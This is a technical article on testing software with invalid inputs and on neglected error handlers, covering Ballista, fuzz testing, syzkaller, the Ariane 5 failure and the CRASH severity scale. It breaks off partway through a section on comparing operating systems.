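# Testing software with invalid inputs, and the neglect of error-handling code

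## What exceptional inputs and error handlers are

Robustness testing examines how a program behaves when it receives input its author did not plan for or runs under bad conditions. For example, a tester might pass a function a file that no longer exists, or a reference to memory the program does not own, and record whether the function reports the problem clearly, returns a wrong answer or crashes. The closely related study of error handling concerns code that runs only after something has gone wrong. Because this code rarely runs, its mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

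Research on invalid inputs and on error handling developed around conventional software. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes how the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested operating systems by sending them many invalid requests. Later, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues) traced 92% of the catastrophic failures it studied in distributed systems to incorrect handling of errors that the software had correctly signalled. Questions about invalid inputs and error handling now also arise for AI systems that operate other software.

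### One call, three outcomes

A program that needs data from a file does not fetch it from the disk itself. It makes an operating-system call: a function call that the operating system, the software in charge of the machine's hardware, carries out for the program. POSIX (the Portable Operating System Interface) is the standard that fixes the names, arguments and behaviour of these calls, so that programmers can move a program from one system to another. The POSIX call for reading takes three arguments:

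`read(file, buffer, length)`

The first argument is a file descriptor, a small number the operating system gave the program when it opened the file. The second is a pointer, the address in memory where the data should go. The third is the maximum number of bytes to fetch.

The Open Group's *pread, read*, the reference page for the call, gives an example of valid use that sets aside a 20-byte buffer and asks for 20 bytes. The call returns the number of bytes it has read, which may be fewer than 20 if the file has fewer left, and is zero at the end of the file. The program therefore has to interpret the result even when the call succeeds.

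Some invalid uses return an error code. If the program has already closed the file, for example, the call returns −1 and sets the variable `errno` to EBADF ("bad file descriptor"). Every system that follows the standard must detect this case. The program keeps running and can respond to the error.

An invalid use of a function may crash the program. Suppose the file and the length are valid but the buffer is a null pointer, a special value that by convention points to nothing. POSIX has an error code for bad addresses, EFAULT, but The Open Group (2024) acknowledges in the general part of the standard that systems cannot reliably detect them. The operating system may instead send the program a signal for an address violation, which normally kills it.

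Whether a bad pointer produces an error code or a crash depends on the system, and sometimes on the call. The Linux manual page *read(2)* lists the error EFAULT for a buffer outside the program's accessible memory, so on Linux a null buffer produces an error code. On several of the systems in the Ballista tests, `write` crashed the program when it received a null buffer and a non-zero length. Linux runs some of its time-reporting calls inside the calling program for speed, and a bad pointer passed to one of these causes a crash. In a mailing-list message that Weinberg replied to, a developer recalled that this change had led to bug reports because some tests relied on the old error code.

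A program can also crash after passing `read` a valid address. The operating system has no record of the buffer's size, so if the program asks for 400 bytes and the buffer holds 20, the system will usually write the other 380 bytes over whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. The program may then crash immediately, much later or not at all.

Kropp and colleagues divide inputs into those that should work, those for which the specification requires an error, and those for which the specification leaves the behaviour open. An exceptional input is any input outside what a component is meant to accept, such as a closed file or a null pointer.

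### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the root cause of a problem, such as a bug, a broken disk or a wrong setting. An error is the abnormal state or signal that the fault produces. A failure is the malfunction that users notice.

Code that closes a file too early contains a fault. When the program later calls `read` and gets EBADF, that is an error. If the user then sees an empty document, that is a failure. If the program instead reopens the file and tries again, the user sees nothing wrong and there is no failure.

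*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives a stricter version of the same chain. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never cause a failure. Confusingly, software engineers also use "error" for the human mistake that puts a fault into the code, as Di Leo (2013) points out in *Robustness Evaluation of Software Systems through Fault Injection*. Di Leo uses the word for errors in the running system, as do Yuan and colleagues.

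Kropp and colleagues use an IEEE glossary's definition of robustness, the degree to which a component functions correctly given exceptional inputs or stressful conditions. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can harm a component only through a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. When a function lacks robustness because it does not check for bad pointers, a bad pointer passed to it is the external fault and the missing check is the vulnerability.

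Software signals errors in two main ways. The first is an error code, a value that a function passes back to its caller, like the −1 and EBADF above. It has an effect only if the caller checks it. A program should check `errno` only when the return value indicates an error, because no POSIX function resets the variable to zero and an old code can remain there after a later call succeeds.

In languages such as Java and Ada, an exception is a signal that interrupts the normal flow of a program and passes control to code written to handle it. If there is no such code, the exception usually ends the task or the whole program. The term is easy to confuse with "exceptional input", which is something a component receives and may respond to by raising an exception.

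An error handler is code that runs only after an operation signals an error. In Java it is typically a "catch" block, and in C it is often the branch that runs when a call returns −1. What a handler should do depends on the error. EAGAIN indicates a temporary shortage, so it makes sense to try again later. EBADF points to a mistake in the program, and repeating the call with the same descriptor will fail until something opens a file on it.

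### Two weaknesses

These definitions separate two weaknesses with different remedies. In the first, a component given bad input crashes, hangs or returns a plausible wrong answer when it should have reported an error. In the second, the component reports the error correctly, but its caller mishandles the report.

The second weakness can appear in ordinary programs. Suppose a program reads customer records one after another into the same buffer. On the fourth record, `read` returns −1, but the program doesn't check the return value. The buffer may well still hold the third record, in which case the program processes that customer twice, even though `read` has done what POSIX specifies.

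Programmers must repair the first weakness in the component and the second in its callers, of which there may be thousands. Changing a function to return an error code instead of crashing helps only the callers that check the code. It may make matters worse for the others, because a crash is harder to overlook than an unchecked error code.

The caller can also be an AI agent, which is a language model (an AI system that generates text) that acts by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database and reading their results. A tool call is a request the model writes, naming the tool and its arguments, which the surrounding software executes. A tool error is a result that reports a failed call, for example because a file was missing or a server did not respond in time. An agent that receives a tool error is in the same position as the program that has just received EBADF, except that its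 response comes from whatever the model generates next, whether or not the surrounding software has a handler.

### Why ordinary testing misses both

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, the rule or mechanism that decides whether the outcome is acceptable. Oracles range from trivial to very hard to build. Detecting a crash takes almost no effort, but the easiest way to check that a file system works correctly in every respect may be to compare it with another file system that already does.

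Kropp and colleagues chose the end of that range that takes the least effort. Their specification for every function was "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which they could apply to hundreds of functions without knowing what any of them was for. Such an oracle cannot detect a wrong answer, so the program that processes the third customer twice would pass because it neither crashes nor hangs.

Testers usually measure a system's reliability by running it under a representative workload and counting how often it fails. This is a sensible way to predict ordinary service, but Kropp and colleagues point out that it may not uncover problems caused by strange values from bugs in other modules. According to the testing literature they cite, certain mature test suites have four or five "dirty" tests, which check invalid conditions, for every test of correct conditions.

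Even deliberate tests can miss a weakness if one argument's value hides the effect of another. On several systems, a call to `write` with a length of zero returns normally whatever the other arguments are. A tester who tried a null buffer only with a length of zero would wrongly conclude that `write` handles null buffers.

Error handlers are also hard to test because a tester has to make the error happen before the handler will run. Disks and connections rarely fail when a tester needs them to. Fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault or error to observe the response, exists largely for this reason.

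Many teams measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute. Coverage describes only the code that exists, so a high figure can be falsely reassuring. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008), a short note for programmers, gives the example of a function that can return three values: success, a recoverable error and a fatal error. The calling code checks for the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for the fatal error and one for success, yield 100% coverage, although the program has no code to handle the recoverable error. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the bug, but it would look redundant because it would not raise coverage.

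The same holds for a component that should reject bad input. Coverage can show that no test has exercised an existing check for null pointers, but it can't show that a check is missing, because it measures only code that exists.

Coverage is more useful for finding handlers that exist but have never run, since they show up as unexecuted lines, provided that someone examines those lines. It doesn't show whether a handler that ran did the right thing, and checking that again requires an oracle.

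### Ariane 5 flight 501

Both weaknesses contributed to the failure of the European Ariane 5 rocket's first flight on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine started its ignition sequence, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry, reported in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), reconstructed the failure from flight data, the recovered navigation units and the software.

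Ariane 5 carried two identical navigation units, one active and one on standby, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement and sent the results to the main computer. Their software was nearly the same as Ariane 4's. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, because on Ariane 4 this had allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold. Engineers had used that feature once, in 1989.

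In this alignment code, one instruction converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The value described the flight correctly and was exceptional only as an input to the conversion.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload within the 80% limit they had set, and reasoned that the other three either could not physically grow too large or had a wide safety margin. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

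The component lacked a check, but the processor did detect the overflow and raise an exception. The error handling then followed the specification, which required the processor to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down. The designers had random hardware failures in mind, for which it is reasonable to give up on one unit and switch to the other. But the standby unit ran the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

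Lions and the other board members concluded that the decision to stop the processor, not the overflow by itself, doomed the mission. They recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that designers confine an exception, where feasible, to the task in which it arises. Since the alignment task was useless by then, a handler that stopped only that task would probably not have harmed the flight.

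The tests had missed all this because nobody had run the real navigation unit through the countdown and trajectory of Ariane 5. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against environmental stress. The project had also run many complete flight simulations, some with simulated equipment failures, but these used software models in place of the two navigation units, partly because the engineers regarded the real ones as already fully qualified. After the accident, a simulation that used the units' actual software and the flight's trajectory data reproduced the whole chain of events.

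The board traced the handling of the exception to a view within the programme that software should be considered correct until shown to be faulty. It argued that engineers should instead assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

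## How invalid inputs are generated

Engineers who follow the Ariane board's advice to assume that software is faulty until tests show otherwise need many invalid inputs. Writing these by hand is slow because a tester has to learn what each function does before working out how to misuse it, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them automatically. In the Ballista project, Kropp and colleagues combined values from prepared lists, while a group at the University of Wisconsin fed programs random characters. Many newer tools make random changes to inputs and keep the versions that reach new parts of the code.

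### Ballista's prepared values

Ballista tests one function call at a time. Its programmers wrote lists of test values for data types rather than for individual functions, so Ballista needs only a function's name and argument types to test it. For `read`, it uses the lists for file descriptors, buffers and integers.

Each list mixes ordinary values with awkward ones. The integers include 0, 1, −1, the largest number the type can hold, and powers of two and the numbers next to them. The pointers include the null pointer, the address of memory the program has already freed, and addresses near the end of a buffer. The file descriptors include −1 and descriptors for a file open for reading, a file open for writing, and a file the test deleted after opening it.

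Some of these values need preparation. For example, a descriptor for an open file requires a file. Each test value therefore has a constructor, code that sets up whatever the value needs, and a destructor, code that removes it. The constructor for a readable file creates the file, puts data in it, opens it and supplies the descriptor. The constructor for the integer 0 only supplies 0, and its destructor does nothing. A test value typically took between one and fifteen lines of C.

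A single test runs as follows:

1. Ballista starts a new process (a separate running program), which makes a crash easy to detect.
2. The constructors set up one chosen value for each argument.
3. The process calls the function once.
4. The destructors undo what the constructors set up.

The operating system reports whether the process ended abnormally, and a timer catches calls that never return. Any other outcome counts as a pass. That includes calls that return the wrong error code or none, even though the project's scale for grading failures has classes for both.

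Ballista normally tries every combination of values. The lists for the three arguments of `read` have 13, 15 and 16 entries, which gives 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 test cases. A fourth argument with 16 values would raise the total to 49,920. Most POSIX functions need fewer than 5,000 cases, which take less than a minute to run. For the seven functions that need more, Ballista selects 5,000 combinations pseudo-randomly, and it selects the same ones every time. When Kropp and colleagues compared these samples with exhaustive runs, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point.

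The lists need valid values because a function may stop at the first bad argument. If every descriptor in the list were invalid, `read` could return EBADF each time without touching the buffer, and 3,120 tests would not show how it handles bad pointers. The list of lengths also needs a valid number above zero, as the earlier `write` example showed.

Kropp and colleagues needed only 20 data types, with 190 test values in total, to test 233 POSIX functions. A string is an argument to 71 of them. `read` and `write` take the same types, so once the values for `read` exist, testing `write` takes almost no extra work. The researchers ran the tests on ten operating systems without changing the code, and a full run took about three hours.

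The method has two main limits. The programmers chose the values from their experience of software defects, and they acknowledged that the lists do not cover every exceptional condition. Ballista also makes only one call per test, so it can miss failures that depend on a sequence of calls. Constructors partly make up for this by putting the system into a state that would otherwise take several calls to reach, but only for sequences that someone thought of. One version of Digital Unix, for example, appeared to crash only after two or three test cases in a row.

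### Random input

The Wisconsin group's method began by accident. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the group, one member was connected to his office computer by telephone on a stormy night in 1988, and the weather put noise on the line. Miller, Cooksey and Moore recall in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* that the stray characters were expected, but it was a surprise that they crashed important and commonly used programs. The group then set out to produce the same effect deliberately, and called this fuzz testing.

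The tool they wrote, `fuzz`, prints random characters. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, give this example of its use:

`fuzz 100000 -o outfile | eqn`

The command sends up to 100,000 random characters to `eqn`, a program for typesetting equations, and saves a copy in a file. The tester can choose which characters to include and can fix the seed, the number from which the generator computes its sequence, to repeat a test exactly. As with Ballista, a program fails the test if it crashes or hangs. The online overview *Robustness testing* classes both methods as tests of a program's interface that need no further oracle, meaning no other way to judge whether the program behaved correctly.

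Fuzzing takes even less preparation than Ballista because the generator uses no information about the program's expected input. Random input works well for text utilities, which have to process whatever characters arrive, but it would work badly for a call like `read`. If a program has three files open, only three of about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers are valid descriptors, so nearly every random call would fail with EBADF.

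The group published its first results in 1990 and has repeated the experiment several times since:

| Year | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line utilities on several versions of Unix | 25–33% |
| 1995 | The same kind of utilities on seven commercial versions of Unix | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux utilities | 9% |
| 1995 | Utilities from the free-software project GNU | 6% |
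| 2000 | Graphical programs on Windows NT, given valid keyboard and mouse events | 45% |
| 2006 | Command-line utilities on Mac OS X | 7% (10 of 135) |
| 2006 | Graphical programs on Mac OS X | 73% (22 of 30) |
| 2020 | Command-line utilities on Linux | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | Command-line utilities on macOS | 16% (12 of 76) |
| 2020 | Command-line utilities on FreeBSD | 19% (15 of 78) |

Commercial Unix improved between the 1990 and 1995 studies. The failure rate fell from 29% to 23% on SunOS and from 33% to 18% on HP-UX, though many of the 1990 bugs remained. The most common cause of failure in both the 1995 and 2006 studies was careless use of pointers and arrays. Typically, a loop copied input into a fixed-size buffer until it met a particular character, such as the end of a line, without checking whether the buffer was full.

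Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, found higher failure rates than earlier studies, which had reported 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for Mac OS X in 2006. The figures are good evidence that these programs have not become more robust, but weak evidence that they have become less so, because both the test files and the set of utilities had changed. The largest 2020 files had about 100 million characters, compared with 100,000 in the earlier studies. Three of the nine Linux failures required more than 100,000 characters. Without them, the Linux rate would be 6 of 74, or 8%, about the same as in 1995.

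Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities that programmers had rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents many pointer and array errors. None of them crashed, but three hung. Two of those three would eventually have finished, but would have taken more than a day on very large inputs.

Random input can also expose code that ignores errors from the functions it calls. In the 2020 study, an unmatched quotation mark crashed the file-transfer program `ftp` on FreeBSD. The library function that splits up the command line returned an error value and left one of its results unset, but the calling code used that result without checking for the error. In 1995 the group tested for this weakness directly by making requests for memory fail, as if the machine had run out. Almost half of the programs they tested this way crashed.

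Graphical programs take their input as events and messages, so the group had to generate those instead of characters. In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (2000), Forrester and Miller sent more than 30 programs random but valid keystrokes and mouse clicks, which crashed 21% of them and hung another 24%. They also sent messages of valid types with random contents, and 82% or 97% of the programs failed, depending on which system function delivered the messages. Some types of message contain pointers, which the programs apparently followed without checking. The 45% failure rate from keystrokes and clicks is arguably more worrying, because any user could produce that input.

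### Using coverage to guide the search

Purely random input seldom gets past a program's first few checks. Suppose a program checks the second byte of a file for a bug-triggering value only if the first byte is the letter P. A random file has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting both bytes right. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches. It needs about 256 tries to find a file that starts with P, which it keeps because it reached new code. If it then varies only the second byte, it needs about another 256 tries to trigger the bug.

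The slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* describe how the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop generates inputs. The fuzzer adds code to the program to record each step from one location in its code to the next. If an input produces a step that no earlier input has produced, the fuzzer saves that input and alters it to make more.

The main tool of this kind for operating systems is syzkaller, an open-source fuzzer developed by Google. It tests the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out calls such as `read`. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) notes that syzkaller focuses on Linux but developers have adapted it to other kernels, including those of FreeBSD and Windows. When syzkaller finds a bug, it can output a small program meant to trigger the bug again.

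The problem of the random descriptor also arises with kernel calls. *SyzHarness* (2026) explains that syzkaller needs descriptions of which calls exist and how to construct their inputs. People have traditionally written these descriptions by hand. Syzkaller also has "pseudo-syscalls", which package several preparation steps so that the fuzzer can use them as a single call. They do much the same job as Ballista's constructors. Unlike Ballista, syzkaller makes sequences of calls and uses coverage to decide which to pursue. It also looks for failures in the kernel, so a bad pointer that kills only the calling program does not count as a bug, though Ballista would count it as a failure.

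Google runs syzkaller continuously through a service called syzbot, which publishes the bugs it finds. For *SoK*, a review of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) collected 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed and 364 that were still open. The median time from first crash to fix was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. Where the dates allowed a breakdown, about a third of the delay on average came after the fix, while syzbot confirmed that the bug was gone. Bai and colleagues conclude that finding kernel bugs is no longer the main bottleneck, because fuzzers find them faster than maintainers can deal with them.

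Some of these bugs are hard to reproduce. Kropp and colleagues could repeat almost every Ballista failure they checked by running a single test case on its own, but 27% of the fixed bugs in Bai and colleagues' data had no program that reproduced them. Many kernel bugs depend on the exact timing of several activities running at once, and repeating the same calls doesn't recreate that timing.

Much recent work tries to produce the descriptions automatically. Bai and colleagues cite KernelGPT, which uses a language model to write descriptions that previously required experts. *Symbolon* (2026) describes a different technique that rewrites kernel code into a form an analysis tool can handle more easily. The resulting descriptions raised coverage on 7 of 10 parts of the kernel and increased distinct crashes from 12 to 18. A longer run found 21 Linux bugs that syzbot had not reported, though maintainers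 had acknowledged only two of them at the time of writing.

Coverage is an imperfect guide, because a test can run a faulty line of code without using the values that trigger the bug. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) describes a test of syzkaller on eBPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs supplied by users inside the kernel. Syzkaller reached 47% of the file that checks whether such programs are safe and 53% of the file that translates them into machine code, but it found no bugs in either. All three kinds of reproducible crash were in another file. Conversely, *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which reviews recent fuzzers, reports that a syzkaller extension called Psyzkaller raised branch coverage by only 5% to 7% but more than doubled the number of crashes.

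### What each method finds and costs

The studies above used different programs and different inputs, so their failure rates can't show which method of generating inputs is best. Johansson, Suri and Murphy, in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, compared three methods on one system, Windows CE. They intercepted calls between the operating system and three device drivers, the programs that control a serial port, a network connection and a storage card. In each test they corrupted one argument of one call and checked whether test applications still worked.

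The first method flipped a single bit of the argument, which gives up to 32 tests per argument. The second chose values by data type, as Ballista does. For an ordinary integer there were seven: the original value plus one, the original value minus one, 1, 0, −1 and the two extremes of the type. The third was fuzzing, with 15 random values per argument. Added up over the three drivers, the results were:

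| Method | Tests | Crashed or hung the whole system | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 5,742 | 215 (3.7%) | 76 hours |
| Data-type values | 946 | 25 (2.6%) | 10 hours |
| Random values | 3,495 | 98 (2.8%) | 40 hours |

Bit flips caused by far the most failures, mainly because there were so many bit-flip tests. Each of the three methods crashed or hung the system two to three times per hour of testing.

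The more important difference was which functions each method exposed. Bit flips identified the most functions through which a bad argument could bring down the system, including four that the other methods missed, though fuzzing also found one that neither of the others did. Johansson and colleagues suggest that bit flips found more because a flipped bit can leave a value close to the correct one. A random 32-bit number is unlikely to look like a valid pointer, so even a basic check will usually reject it. Changing one of a pointer's lowest bits may give an address that still lies in the program's memory but refers to the wrong data.

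Tests with data-type values took the least time to run but the most work to set up, because the testers had to record the type of every argument and define test values for 22 types. Bit flips and fuzzing don't require this information. The setup work is only done once, and Johansson and colleagues consider it acceptable if developers repeat the tests regularly.

They also proposed a combination of bit flips and fuzzing. Nearly all the functions that bit flips exposed were sensitive to changes in the lowest ten bits, so they flipped only those and the highest bit, and added ten random values per argument. This exposed the same functions as the full sets of bit flips and random values, with 49% of the tests. But they chose the bits after seeing which ones had caused failures, and measured the reduction in tests on the same three drivers. They acknowledge that the pattern is specific to their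 system, so a tester working on another system would first have to find out which bits matter there.

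## The CRASH scale

In the Windows CE comparison, Johansson and colleagues counted crashes and hangs of the whole system, whereas Ballista also counts crashes that end only the calling program. Comparing such results requires grading failures by severity, because a frozen computer causes users far more trouble than a wrong error code. Koopman, Sung and colleagues proposed the CRASH scale for this purpose in their 1997 paper, *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*. They were writing for engineers who wanted to use off-the-shelf operating systems in critical equipment, usually without access to the source code.

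They tested five operating systems, using a smaller set of prepared values than Ballista's. To decide which calls to test, they counted the calls that ordinary tools, such as a text editor and a compiler, made on a graduate student's workstation. They chose the seven most frequent, including `read`, `write` and `open`.

### The five classes

CRASH is an acronym for five classes of failure: Catastrophic, Restart, Abort, Silent and Hindering. A "task" in the definitions is a running program.

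A failure is Catastrophic when a call to the operating system crashes or hangs other tasks or the whole system. The user typically has to reset the machine, although restarting the operating system may be enough. For example, Kropp and colleagues found that a single call to `munmap` on Irix 6.2, which returns a region of memory to the system, could crash the computer so badly that someone had to reboot it by hand.

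In a Restart failure, only the calling task hangs, and the user has to kill and restart it. On QNX 4.22, some calls to `write` with a null buffer caused this failure.

An Abort failure ends the calling task abnormally, as when `write` crashes a program that passed it a null buffer. If the operating system instead handles the bad address internally and returns an error code, no Abort failure has occurred, because the program is still running and can respond.

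In a Silent failure, the caller passes invalid arguments and receives no error code, and the task neither crashes nor hangs. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a call to open a file that receives a null pointer instead of a filename and reports success. The program then continues as if the file were open.

A Hindering failure returns an incorrect error code. For example, a call might report an invalid memory address when only the file descriptor was invalid. A programmer who trusted that code would look for the bug in the wrong place, and an error handler might replace the buffer and retry the call, which would fail again. When several arguments are invalid, more than one code can be correct, so a code counts as Hindering only if none of the arguments could justify it.

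Kropp and colleagues later listed a sixth outcome, Pass, for calls that return properly, with or without an appropriate error code. A call that returns EBADF when given a closed file is a Pass.

The classes also affect the caller's error handler differently. After an Abort or a Restart failure, the handler usually can't run because the program has crashed or hung. After a Silent failure nothing triggers it, and after a Hindering failure it runs with incorrect information about the error.

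### Detecting the classes

A crashed computer can't record its own crash, so Koopman and colleagues used two computers connected by a network. The test computer ran the operating system under test and two tasks. The Benchmark task made the calls and sent each result to the other computer. The Starter task launched the Benchmark, relaunched it when necessary and regularly sent a message to show that the Starter was still running. The second computer ran the Watchdog task, which logged the results and detected when messages stopped.

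The combination of messages gives the class:

| Benchmark | Starter | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | Does not respond | Catastrophic |
| Does not respond, but the system still lists it as active | Responds | Restart |
| Has ended abnormally | Responds | Abort |
| Reports success for an invalid call | Responds | Silent |
| Reports an error code that does not fit the mistake | Responds | Hindering |

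An Abort failure did not end the run, because the Watchdog signaled the Starter to relaunch the Benchmark, which could resume from any point in the list of tests.

The arrangement can detect damage to other tasks only if the Starter stops responding, so a call that corrupted an unrelated program while leaving the Starter alone would not count as Catastrophic. Detecting a Restart failure requires a time limit, and whatever the limit, a call that exceeds it may just be very slow. Koopman and colleagues set a cautious limit. Their 2,059 tests took less than an hour, most of it spent waiting for that limit to expire.

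Ballista left out functions such as `exit`, which never returns, and `kill`, which is meant to send signals, because tests for crashes and hangs would count their normal behavior as failure. Kropp and colleagues left Catastrophic failures, in which the whole system crashes, out of their failure rates because the recorded data was hard to preserve when the machine went down.

### Why the scale grades effects

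Koopman and colleagues classified failures by their effect on the user and did not try to find the bug behind each one. Most users of an off-the-shelf operating system could not have found these bugs without the source code.

One bug can produce many failures, so failure counts can be misleading. The 1997 tests for `write` combined seven file descriptors, nine buffers and eight lengths, for a total of 504 cases. A null buffer appears in 7 × 8 = 56 of them, so a single missing check for null pointers could cause as many as 56 failures. Another system with several unrelated bugs that each affect only one or two cases would look much better, despite having more bugs.

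Koopman and colleagues gave three replies. A user choosing a system cares how many opportunities it has to fail, not how many mistakes the vendor made. Root causes are hard to find even with source code, so nobody could grade systems by them automatically or without the vendor's help. And if one bug causes many failures, the vendor can fix it in the next release and the score will improve sharply.

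The third reply is a reasonable answer to a vendor who thinks the count unfair, but it also means that a large improvement between releases might reflect a single added line of code. Koopman and colleagues recommended treating only large differences between systems as significant. Kropp and colleagues made the same distinction a year later, writing that their results counted opportunities for eliciting faulty responses and did not estimate the number of bugs.

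The argument about opportunities also depends on which inputs real programs produce. Programmers chose the test values by intuition, and the 56 cases with a null buffer count the same whether programs pass null buffers every day or almost never.

### Response regions

Grading failures by effect does not show which ones share a cause. To recover some of that information, Koopman and colleagues mapped the inputs, with one axis for each argument, and marked every combination of values with the response it produced. A response region is a range of input values that all produce the same response, such as one class of failure. Earlier researchers had called the ranges of values in which failures occur "error crystals". Response regions differ in also showing how severe the failures are.

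For `write`, the map is a three-dimensional block of 504 cells. On QNX 4.22, all the failures occurred with three of the seven descriptor values: a file open for reading, a file open for reading and writing, and the number 0. The number 0 is the valid descriptor for standard input, from which a program normally reads what the user types. Every response to the other four values (a closed file, a deleted file, an altered descriptor and −1) was correct.

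In the three affected slices, some calls with a buffer of null or −1 hung the task, which is a Restart failure. Several other combinations produced Silent failures.

QNX most likely rejected the other four descriptors before it used the buffer, so a bad buffer could do harm only when the descriptor had passed that check. Koopman and colleagues could not look at the source code to confirm such explanations. The slice for files open only for reading is odd, because `write` should refuse such a file whatever the buffer contains. QNX may have checked that the file was open but not yet that the program was allowed to write to it.

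A map like this shows the system's maintainers where to start looking. Users who can't change the operating system can use it to write a wrapper, a small function that checks the arguments before making the call. A wrapper for `write` on QNX could return an error code whenever the buffer is null or −1, which would prevent those hangs until the vendor fixed the cause. It would not stop every bad pointer, since the address of freed memory looks like any other address.

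The maps show only the values that someone chose to test, and they are hard to draw for functions with more than three arguments. "Correct" means only that the call returned a suitable success or error result. Nobody checked whether `write` had put the right bytes in the file.

### Which class is worst

For someone using an ordinary workstation, the letters of CRASH list failures from most to least severe. A Catastrophic failure may destroy unsaved work in every open program, while a Hindering failure may only make a bug harder to diagnose.

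A software developer might worry more about Silent failures. When an Abort failure occurs during testing, the developer knows that something is wrong and roughly where. After a Silent failure, the program continues with bad data, and the effects may appear much later in unrelated code, or only after customers have the software. In 1996, QNX's support staff similarly treated Abort failures as bugs in the application. Koopman and colleagues conceded that this was true "from a certain point of view".

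Designers of fault-tolerant systems have a different reason to reorder the scale. They typically rely on components failing fast, meaning that a broken component stops immediately and visibly so that another can take over. Suppose an active server has a standby. If the active server crashes, the standby detects the lost connection and takes over. If the active server hangs, the standby may not take over for some time. If it returns wrong answers while appearing healthy, the standby may never take over.

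Koopman and colleagues expected designers of fail-fast systems to worry most about Restart failures, Silent failures, and the Catastrophic failures in which the machine hangs. An Abort failure, which is in the middle of the scale for a workstation user, is close to what a fail-fast design needs. But stopping quickly doesn't help if the standby has the same fault, as on Ariane 5.

The CRASH scale leaves out recovery time, so two systems with identical results could keep their users waiting for different lengths of time. In *Benchmarking The Dependability of Windows NT4, 2000 and XP*, Kalakech, Kanoun and colleagues found that the three systems were similarly robust to erroneous behaviour by applications but differed noticeably in their reaction and restart times. On all three, restart time also depended significantly on the state of the application, mainly on whether it had hung or aborted.

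Because users differ in these ways, Koopman and colleagues refused to combine the five classes into a weighted total, although they acknowledged that doing so was tempting and traditional. In their tests, QNX had many Abort failures. FTX, which ran on high-availability computers made by Stratus, was substantially more robust overall and was the only one of the five systems with no Restart failures. But FTX had Silent failures, and Koopman and colleagues noted that QNX did better if those were the main concern. A total that gave enough weight to Silent failures would therefore have ranked QNX above FTX.

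They reported each class separately and suggested comparing systems at the highest class in which failures still occurred. They hoped that vendors would eliminate Restart failures first, and that buyers could then compare Abort failures. This method brings back a fixed order, because a system with one Restart failure would rank below a system with no Restart failures and thousands of Silent ones. That order suits workstation users better than it suits designers of fault-tolerant systems.

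Kropp and colleagues published a single figure for each system, the normalized failure rate. It counts Abort and Restart failures equally and excludes the other three classes, so a low rate is weak evidence that a system has few Silent failures.

### Why Silent and Hindering failures are hard to detect

A tester has to know that a call should have failed to recognise a Silent failure, and which error codes would have been acceptable to recognise a Hindering one. Koopman and colleagues had only seven calls to consider, so they could find both kinds of failure by searching their log for wrong results.

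Ballista's lists of values don't record whether a value is valid, because that depends on the function that receives it. A descriptor for a file open for reading is valid for `read` and invalid for `write`, but Ballista takes it from the same list for both. To supply the missing information, someone would have to specify the correct response for each of 233 functions. In 1998 Kropp and colleagues did not know how to detect Silent and Hindering failures on that scale without such specifications, so Ballista counted both as passes.

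Even a complete specification would leave doubtful cases. Computers usually protect memory in pages, blocks of perhaps 4,096 bytes. One of the 1997 test values was a pointer to the last byte of a 16-byte buffer. A call to `read` that asks for 16 bytes at that address can overrun the buffer, and the hardware will usually not detect the overrun, because the extra bytes land on a page the program is allowed to use.

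Koopman and colleagues thought it unreasonable to blame the operating system for not reporting invalid requests it had no practical way to detect, so when they counted Silent failures they treated only the addresses 0 and −1 as bad. They also left out cases such as zero-length calls to `write`, for which the other arguments may not matter. Their counts are therefore conservative and omit many invalid requests that went unreported.

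### Estimating Silent failures by comparing systems

Later Ballista papers estimated Silent failures by comparing operating systems with one another, which was possible because Ballista runs the same tests on every system. Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, tested up to 233 functions on each of 15 systems, which gave as many as 15 responses to the same call.

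The comparison treats an error code from one system as evidence that the input was exceptional. If another system reports success on the same test, that is a suspected Silent failure. If every system reports success, the comparison treats the input as valid.

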